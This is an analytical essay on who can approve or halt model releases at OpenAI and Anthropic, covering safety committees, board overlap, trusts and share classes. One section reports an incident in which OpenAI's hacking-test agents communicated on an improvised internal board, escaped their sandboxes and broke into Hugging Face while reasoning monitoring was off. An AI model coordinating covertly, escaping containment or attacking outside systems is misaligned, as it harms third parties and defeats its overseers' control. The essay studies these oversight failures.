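The meaning of "safety and security" is unclear too. The mission-only rule covers everything the committee does, so the committee can apparently bring a subject under the rule by taking it up, but it has to hear about the subject first. Not For Private Gain (2026) asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A reorganisation of the safety staff could matter as much as a release, because it affects which dangers the company notices. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to *OpenAI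 preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### How a disputed release reaches the committee

OpenAI's internal procedure for dangerous capabilities is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This second version, from April 2025, was still current in September 2026. OpenAI was preparing another in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but no replacement seems to have appeared since. The procedure works as follows:

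1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, or SAG, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. SAG decides whether the model has reached the "High" or "Critical" threshold, or asks for deeper tests.
2. For a model that has reached a threshold, staff report on how it could cause severe harm and how well the safeguards work. SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate.
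3. OpenAI's management makes the final decision and may reject SAG's recommendation.
4. The SSC oversees management's decision.

Suppose SAG finds that a new model could help someone attack power grids and that its safeguards are too weak. If management accepts SAG's advice, it holds the model back and the SSC need not act. But SAG has no veto, so management can overrule it and release the model unless the SSC or the Group's board stops the release. At most, the procedure is a two-key rule, in which a release needs the agreement of both management and the SSC.

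SAG does have the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. In November 2026 OpenAI said its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the SSC, which leaves open who chooses which decisions go to them.

Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, exposed a gap in the framework. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt its development until the company has specified good enough safeguards. The framework does not specify any, because OpenAI expected to update it before a model reached that threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It tightened its controls and paused much of the work on the model, but let some training continue under the new requirements. On 1 September it rated Astra as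 Critical, though it had still not updated the framework.

Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised the new safeguards when it should have drawn them from an existing standard. OpenAI could answer that the framework only requires it to specify safeguards, not to do so in any particular place, and the wording may support that. But a safety committee will find it hard to hold management to a standard management has only just written.

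OpenAI published a second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys externally and leaves out SAG's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. In announcing the new rules, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and goes beyond what the law requires. Both descriptions can be true. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each violation of the newer framework, but apparently not for breaking the stricter promises that appear only in the older one.

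### The six questions

The answers to the six questions from earlier depend on the decision:

| Question | Releasing a model | Continuing a training run | Dismissing the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may approve? | Management, probably with the SSC | Management | The Group's board |
| Who may stop it? | The SSC or the Group's board | Management, the Group's board and perhaps the SSC | The Foundation, by replacing directors in time |
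| What happens without a decision? | It depends on whether the SSC must approve or object | The run continues | He stays |
| Who breaks a tie? | Nobody, if the SSC ties | Nobody, if the SSC ties | The Foundation, by replacing directors |
| How fast? | No published deadline | Staff should pause within 30 minutes of a serious alert they cannot dismiss | As fast as the board can meet |
| Who is told? | The SSC's chair, if the Group's board hears of it | The SSC's chair, if the Group's board hears of it | The Group's directors and the board's observers |

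The SSC's power over training is uncertain because the memorandum mentions halting only "the release of models or AI systems", and a training run is not a release. But the committee oversees safety practices in the development of models as well as their deployment, and its approval right extends to the Group's actions in that area. The committee would therefore have a decent argument that it can stop a run, though the run might continue while it made that argument.

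As the last row shows, Kolter may attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, and he receives everything on safety that the board receives. But these rights don't give him access to information that management keeps from the board.

OpenAI has a better answer to the problem raised at the start, in which a safety committee demands six months of tests and the company's board refuses to pay for them. The Group must give the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This tie-breaker is sensible because it favours the side that needs the help. But the Group directors who would refuse that help also hold most of the votes on the Foundation's board.

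### Nine people on both boards

OpenAI chose overlapping boards "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit. Two separate boards could each reject what the other wanted, and a company would not be safer if it could not decide how to respond to a dangerous model.

The drawback is that directors mostly oversee themselves. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman". Not For Private Gain raises divided loyalty as the greater concern, because the same person owes duties to the mission on one board and to a business on the other. The agreements require outside lawyers and the Group's compliance chief to jointly provide yearly training on both sets of duties.

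The two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board have little power to change the outcome there. Suppose everyone attends, ordinary majorities decide, and the Group's board votes five to four for a release. If the two other Foundation directors side with the four, the Foundation's board opposes the release six to five. But if the Group's board votes six to three, the two can raise the minority only to five, and the majority wins on both boards. If all nine agree, the Foundation would need ten directors who sit only on its board to outvote them.

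Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director on the Foundation's board who was not also on the Group's. If the Group's board had split five to four, his vote could have produced a five-five tie at the Foundation, which would have left the Group's decision standing. Now that a second such director has been appointed, the two could join the minority and reverse the decision six to five. There is no public sign that the boards have disagreed about a release.

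The new director is Paul Christiano, who led research at OpenAI until 2021 on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The OpenAI Foundation also put him on the SSC and made him a non-voting observer on the Group's board. He works for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. According to a footnote in the announcement, he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal must apply to his government job, since it would otherwise leave him almost nothing to do on the SSC.

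Christiano announced the move on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI's deadline for naming a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain had complained earlier that OpenAI had not yet chosen one. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY had joined both boards in July.

Christiano's appointment satisfies the Delaware commitment, which requires two Foundation directors who are not on the Group's board. California's wording is slightly different: it refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, and OpenAI wrote that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone. Read strictly, this required one of the directors from 2025 to leave the Group's board, but a looser reading is that Christiano qualifies because he was a current director by the deadline. Neither attorney general appears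 to have objected, and the looser reading achieves the apparent purpose. Still, adding Christiano left all nine shared directors in place, while moving an existing director would have reduced the overlap between the boards.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He is therefore unlikely to approve releases out of politeness. But he and Kolter may not be able to decide anything without the SSC's other members. The agreements require only the SSC's chair to stay off the Group's board, so the other members can be directors of both the Foundation and the Group. By default, a majority of the Foundation's board can also change the committee's membership. This probably would not count as changing the committee's authority, which would require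 notice to California.

Several of the shared directors have other interests in OpenAI's success. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors who served before Christiano as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Vélez and Vince run companies that buy from OpenAI. Most of the Group's directors must be independent, but the Group's board decides who qualifies. Being a customer is a weaker conflict than owning shares, and a customer may want safe products more than early ones. The conflict would matter most if a halt threatened something the director's own company was waiting for.

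### Two delays

Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, is the best evidence that the SSC uses its power. He recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and said the committee's requests for information before its final review had caused delays many other times. He testified that management had not pushed back.

This is more than most company boards could show, and Not For Private Gain accepted it as proof that OpenAI had kept its promise about the committee's authority. But Kolter apparently did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. He had chaired the committee since 2024, so one or both delays may have happened before the 2025 agreements. The lack of resistance may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays management could easily accept. A delay that made OpenAI miss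 a major launch would be a better test of the committee's authority.

The committee also depends on the people it oversees. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them. In March 2026 the Foundation named a chief financial officer and leaders for its work in AI safety and life sciences, according to CNA's *OpenAI's nonprofit arm names leaders, plans to spend at least $1 billion*. Their main job seems to be giving away money. Taylor testified that the Foundation was "a grantmaking organization" and that the Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is a fair description of who does the research, but an odd one from the chair of the Foundation, which must be able to overrule the Group.

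### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in of July 2026 tested whether warnings reached anyone who could act on them. OpenAI was using about 1,200 agents, which it meant to keep apart, in tests of their hacking skills. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's own reports, an outside investigation and the press:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
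|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents begin to exchange messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the tests but advise that stopping them "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
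| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI made at least two decisions, on 27 June and 7 July, that a cautious reviewer might have reversed. Neither concerned a release, and staff probably regarded both as technical choices. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that the SSC heard about them, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew of the earlier escapes. OpenAI later gave the committee oversight of the investigation, but Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by September, according to InternetUA.

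Even a part-time committee would have had time to meet and act in the two weeks between the advice of 27 June and the attack. It would have needed a rule that such incidents be referred to it automatically, for example a requirement to report any escape from a sandbox within a day. It is harder to judge whether its members would have stopped the tests, since they would have relied on the same engineers who thought the tests could continue.

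Not For Private Gain goes further and rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. I think that goes beyond the evidence. Staff can misjudge a danger without thinking about shareholders, and no published document shows what the Group's directors considered. The incident is stronger evidence of a failure to monitor and report. OpenAI acknowledged that its software for checking models' reasoning was not running on these tests.

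### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI slowed its own work several times after the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. By then OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model.

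OpenAI does not seem to have named the person or body that ordered any of this. In November it wrote that "we" were pausing training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra when "we need more time to meet our safety standards". "We" could mean Altman, the Group's board or the SSC. Management probably made at least the first judgment about Astra, since the company reached it overnight from tests run in the previous few days, and the framework assigns such judgments to SAG. The SSC exists to make decisions like shelving a release, but management may have shelved this one before the committee had to.

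The pauses therefore show that someone at OpenAI was willing to stop, but not that the Foundation can make the company stop. Only a dispute in which management wanted to continue and the SSC refused to let it would show that, and no such dispute is on record.

The Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and the first was due about a year after the restructuring. Before any report had appeared, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first one to describe each halt or delay the SSC had required, and to publish the contract behind the SSC's approval right. OpenAI could also say who ordered the pauses of 2026 without revealing anything useful to a competitor or an attacker.

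## Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and one board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of the company's seven directors, and stockholders elect the other three. The trust's directors are a majority when all four of their seats are filled, but they outnumbered the others for less than seven weeks between the trust's creation in 2023 and early October 2026.

### How the trust won its majority and lost it

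Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021, two years before the trust was due to elect its first director. When Anthropic announced the final design in 2023, it promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust would elect more directors as time passed and the company raised money.

The board had five seats at the time. Morley and colleagues describe a plan for the trust to elect one director, then two, and eventually three, which is a majority of five but not of seven. Accounts that still give the trust three directors are out of date. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, gives the number as four, as does *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on a draft of the prospectus. Under that draft, stockholders would elect the chief executive, Dario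 Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; and a third director whom Anthropic had not yet named.

The trust appointed its first director, Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent, to the board in 2024. It added Reed Hastings, the chairman of Netflix, in May 2025. It then appointed Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, in February 2026 and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, on 14 April. Kreps resigned in May 2026.

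| Period | The trust's directors | Other directors | Result if each group votes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to May 2025 | 1 | 3 | The others win |
| May 2025 to February 2026 | 2 | 3 | The others win |
| February to April 2026 | 3 | 3 | A tie, which the chief executive breaks |
| April to May 2026 | 4 | 3 | The trust's directors win |
| May to at least 7 October 2026 | 3 | 3 | A tie, which the chief executive breaks |

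Before Hastings joined, the board had four members and could have tied two to two, although the trust had chosen only one of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025) names the four as the two Amodeis, Kreps and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

The three-three split of early 2026 is an inference, because Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell. Anthropic announced in April that Narasimhan's arrival gave the trust's directors a majority. A majority on a board of seven is four, which implies that the trust had appointed three of the previous six directors.

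A rewritten version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the company's rules for handling dangerous models, took effect during those weeks, on 24 February. The board must approve any changes to the policy after consultation with the trust. The trust had chosen two of the five directors if the vote came before Liddell joined, and three of the six if it came afterwards. In either case the other directors could have passed the change, since they held a majority of the five and the chief executive could have broken a tie among the six. There is no record of a tied vote on this or any other question, and all the directors may have agreed.

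Even the majority that the trust's directors held in April and May may have been weaker than it looked. Earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required extra support for certain decisions listed in a private agreement between the company and its investors. According to loops, these decisions needed the consent of either the preferred investors' director or 61% of the directors. Four out of seven is 57%, so the trust's directors would have needed at least one more vote. An amendment in September 2026 removed this requirement from the charter, though the private agreement may still give the investors' director some powers.

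### Four trustees and an unpublished voting rule

Anthropic's board chose the five original trustees. The existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company puts it. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the original five. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee.

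Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. That left Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman who had joined that summer. Stubbs became the fourth trustee in October, filling one of two empty seats. His appointment made a deadlock possible even when every trustee votes, because four votes can split evenly and three cannot.

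Cuéllar's move also raises a question about independence. A trustee who owns no shares may still hope for a job at the company, and so have a reason not to annoy its managers. There is no evidence that such a hope affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. But the trust could remove the temptation by barring trustees from working for Anthropic for two years after they leave.

The rule for settling a split among the trustees is not public. It should be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic does not seem to have published. If the agreement does not cover splits, Delaware's default for joint holders probably applies, and each side of an even split could vote half of the holding. The trust has only one Class T share, which it uses to elect its directors. If two trustees wanted one candidate and two wanted another, each candidate would get half a vote and the seat would stay empty. A two-two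 split over removing a director would leave that director in office.

A fifth trustee could break the tie, but the same four people would have to choose that trustee. They might reject each other's candidates, as the six OpenAI directors did in 2023, because the new member would decide the dispute.

The trustees' one-year terms could end the deadlock somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose two trustees want to remove a director, two want to keep her, and the first term to end belongs to a trustee who wants her removed. If trustees cannot vote on their own renewal, the director's two supporters can outvote the other remaining trustee and let that term lapse, which would give them a majority of two to one. If the first term to end had belonged to one of her supporters, the director would have lost her seat. The agreement may well prevent this, for instance by keeping a trustee in office until the others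 agree on a successor, but then the tie could last indefinitely.

### One share with half of the votes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the structure that took effect with the listing. The public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. Founder LLC, a company whose initial members are the seven co-founders, holds the only Class F share. That share has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Selling more shares to the public does not reduce that percentage.

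The seven founders together own only about a tenth of the company, judging by the share counts Anthropic has disclosed. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which normally have no votes.

Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore decide how to use the Class F share. If six founders remain, a decision still takes four votes, so they could deadlock three to three. Seven founders could also deadlock if one abstains.

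Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose the Class A holders vote 60% for a candidate and 40% against. Their own shares give the candidate 29.9% of the total vote, and the Class F share adds 30.1%, so she wins by 60% to 40%. The Class A holders therefore decide the election, because the Class F share does not change the result.

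When the founders tie, public shareholders therefore decide the vote. The prospectus warns that these Class A holders "generally" cannot affect the outcome of a vote, but a tie is an exception. Three founders who agree with investors can refuse to compromise, because a tie gets them the result they want. The other three have a strong reason to compromise before the vote.

Suppose six founders are left. Three propose a new director who would tolerate long delays for safety, and the other three prefer someone who would release models faster. If Class A holders also prefer the second candidate, he wins. The structure therefore protects the founders from investors only when the founders are united. This way of breaking ties is at least clear and quick, and a random draw or a casting vote for Dario Amodei would have had other drawbacks.

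A founder can lose her place in Founder LLC if she leaves Anthropic, dies or sells too many shares, or if there is "cause" to remove her, according to The Straits Times. Who decides what counts as cause could matter a great deal, because if four founders outvote three, removing one of the four produces a tie and passes the decision to the Class A holders.

As founders leave, control can become more concentrated. Once only three remain, any two of them can direct 50.1% of the vote. The Class F share lapses if the number stays below three for 90 days. The Straits Times' account refers to "co-founders or their successors", so new members may be able to delay the lapse.

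The Class T share never expires. If the Class F share lapses, the trust still elects four directors, and public stockholders elect the other three. KSL reports that Anthropic would then stagger the directors' terms. Stockholders who disliked the board would probably need more than one annual meeting to replace all three of their directors, who would still be a minority of the board.

### A board that is one director short

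While Kreps's seat is empty, the chief executive's casting vote could decide a dispute between the two sides. Under the old charter, he could not use that vote if he had a conflict of interest. Anthropic changed its charter again for the listing, and it is not clear whether he still has a casting vote.

Whether Dario Amodei has a casting vote may not matter in a dispute over a release. If management wants to release a model and the trust's three directors propose a halt, he can use a casting vote to defeat the proposal, and if nobody has one, the tie defeats it. The empty seat therefore reduces the influence of the trust's directors by much more than a quarter, because it takes four of them to stop a release against the wishes of everyone else. A split among the trustees could keep the seat empty, unless the charter lets the trust's remaining directors fill it.

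A vote to dismiss Amodei would be different, because he has an obvious conflict of interest and could not break a tie. If all six directors voted and split evenly, he would keep his job. But if he left the meeting, the trust's three directors could dismiss him by three votes to two under Delaware's default rules.

The two reported members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, are both the trust's directors, so a tie between them would probably be an honest disagreement about the evidence, not a dispute between the trust and the founders. The full board could still take up the question. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but Anthropic does not seem to have given its committee that power. If it hasn't, a tie mainly means that the board gets no recommendation.

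Listed companies normally need independent directors on certain committees. Anthropic can claim exemptions because the founders' votes make it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Financial Express reports that it plans to use one to include directors who are not independent on its nomination and governance committee. Its audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors.

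### Who can stop a release

The Responsible Scaling Policy, rather than the share structure, determines who first decides on a dangerous model. Under the version that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, staff reported on the model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and the *Responsible Scaling Officer*, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether the company could go ahead. If they approved, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before moving forward.

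The February 2026 rewrite changed much of the policy, but there is no sign that it gave the board or the trust a vote on each release. Stokel-Walker found the prospectus unclear about who has the final say. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told him he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" for such decisions to go to the board.

Suppose that a new model seems able to attack the software that controls power grids, and that its safeguards are weak.

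Amodei can hold it back on his own authority. The Responsible Scaling Officer can also stop it if the policy requires both of them to agree, but the 2024 version did not specify what happened if they disagreed. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders. If he still has it, he is harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee, because he has a vote in Founder LLC and does not depend on his salary. But he also has a large stake in the company's success. Financial Express puts his holding at about 242 million shares, worth $27 billion when trading opened, although he has pledged to give away 80% of his equity.

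The board can overrule both executives, but under this procedure their decision stands unless the directors object and somebody calls a meeting before the release date.

The trust has no vote. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can warn the executives, advise the directors or replace those they elected. The charter in force before the listing also entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could use that time to respond, but it had no right to block the action.

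Replacing directors could work if the trustees were united and had candidates ready. If the three directors not elected by the trust all favour the release, all four directors it elected must oppose it. If one of those four supports the release, the trustees would have to replace her with someone who would vote to halt it, which in principle they could do in a day. But they would be replacing an experienced director with a newcomer over how she planned to vote on one question, and the newcomer would have a duty to judge the evidence independently.

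The same structure gives different answers for other decisions:

| Question | Releasing a model | Dismissing the chief executive | Selling the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may approve? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | The board and the stockholders |
| Who may stop it? | Either executive, if both must agree, or the board | Half of the directors, if all vote | The board, or any four founders |
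| What happens without a decision? | The release goes ahead once the executives approve | He stays | There is no sale |
| Who breaks a tie? | The chief executive, if his casting vote survives | Nobody | Class A holders, if the founders are split |
| How fast? | No published deadline for objections | As fast as the board can meet | Probably months |
| Who is told? | The board and the trust | The board | The board and the stockholders |

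The trust and the founders can block each other only in the last of these cases. The founders' votes cannot force a sale of Anthropic if the trust's four directors refuse, and a sale also fails if the board agrees but four founders refuse. Anthropic therefore stays independent by default, which seems reasonable because a sale would be hard to reverse. The founders cannot use the Class F share to force or prevent a release, because a release needs no stockholder vote.

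### Can stockholders overrule the trust?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the best-known criticism of the trust, argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic has never shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. The trust's details were unpublished, so outsiders could not check how many stockholders would have to agree.

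Anthropic had itself disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could make changes without the trustees' agreement. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but included these "failsafe" provisions because the trust was an experiment and the company wanted a way to repair it if it went wrong. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

The argument for some kind of override is reasonable. The trustees choose their own successors, so a group that began to abuse its position could otherwise stay indefinitely. A court can punish misconduct, but trustees can do great damage through bad judgment without breaking any law. But stockholders could also use an override against trustees who were doing what Anthropic had appointed them to do.

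Copies of the charter later revealed some of the voting thresholds. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* set out two ways to change the trust's powers. One required 85% of the general voting power, excluding the trust's own share. The other required approval from three groups: holders of 75% of the founders' voting shares, holders of half of the earliest preferred shares, and holders of 75% of the other voting preferred shares.

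Anyone with more than 15% of the votes could block the first route, and the founders could block the second if they voted together. Amazon and Google could not have forced a change because their shares had no votes. The trust's survival therefore depended mainly on the founders, rather than on the big investors who critics feared would abolish it.

The trust's directors may have had some protection of their own. A commentary also called *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* explains that amending the charter's articles on the trust also needed the approval of 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that meant six directors, including at least three of the trust's four. On the evenly divided board of six, it meant five, including at least two of the trust's three.

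But this protects only what is in the charter. After reading the September 2026 version, loops concluded that it gave other stockholders no way to override the trust, and that even converting the trust's share into an ordinary one needed the trust's consent. Any power to dissolve the trust would therefore have to be in the unpublished trust agreement, and the charter's strictness would not prevent its use.

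### What the listing changed

The listing turned most of the old preferred investors into ordinary stockholders, so thresholds based on their shares had to change. Zvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees vote through new Class E shares, which have no economic rights and carry votes only on limited matters. stol.it's *Anthropic plant vor Börsengang Gründerstimmenmehrheit* reported in September that Anthropic meant these shares to be decisive on certain questions.

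Giving employees a say has advantages, because many joined Anthropic out of worry about dangerous AI and they know more about its models than outside investors do. If the founders wanted to abolish the trust to release a model that frightened their engineers, the engineers could refuse.

In other disputes the employees may side with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023. Anthropic's employees also own shares, which have become much more valuable. If the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive or stopped a lucrative release, managers and staff might unite against them. Unlike OpenAI's staff, who could only threaten to leave, Anthropic's employees may be able to help change the rules.

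The strength of the trust therefore depends on whom it must restrain. It can resist outside investors very well, because they have no practical way to remove its directors. It can also resist the founders unless the employees support them, in which case it may be able to do little more than delay. The delay could still be valuable if changing the structure took several weeks and the trustees used the time to explain their objections publicly. Stokel-Walker describes such changes as difficult because several groups must agree.

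### The people and their record

The designers and the critics also disagree about how the trust exerts influence. Morley and colleagues present it as an addition to the public benefit corporation. The trust can decline to re-elect directors who ignore the public. This influence would be hard to see from outside, because a director who expects the trustees to care about safety may act differently without being told to. The critics look for decisions that the trust changed, and none are on the public record.

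Neither account is independent evidence of how well the trust works. Morley and colleagues were Anthropic's own lawyers, and their essay appeared in 2023, before the trust had elected anyone. Anthropic says lawyers also tested the design for weaknesses, but it names the same people as designers and testers. The critics had no stake in defending the design, but they worked from incomplete documents.

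The trust has since fulfilled one of Anthropic's important promises by electing a majority of the board, about a year before the deadline. There is no public sign that the trust has removed a director or that the directors it elected have outvoted the others. This may mean that the directors all agree, that disputes end privately or that the trustees avoid conflict.

Frazier called the choice of five people for such a consequential job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Their expertise matters too. Zvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four trustees in office after October had led a health organisation, a think tank, a central bank and large scientific projects, and none was mainly known for work on AI safety. The original five included Christiano, who specialised in it. The present trustees may still be good at choosing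 directors, which is their main task. But a trustee who cannot judge a disputed test has to rely on Anthropic's staff or find an adviser, and Anthropic has not published the trust's budget for advice.

The hardest test would be a decision to dismiss Dario Amodei as CEO. The trust cannot dismiss him itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but its four directors could. He would remain on the board, because only stockholders can fill his seat, and the founders hold most of the stockholder votes. His allies could not reinstate him as CEO while the trust's four directors opposed it.

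They would then have to win over the trust's directors, persuade the trustees to replace those directors, or change the trust. OpenAI's directors could bargain in 2023 because their opponents needed them to appoint the new board. If Anthropic's founders and employees can lawfully overrule the trust, the trust's directors would have less bargaining power.
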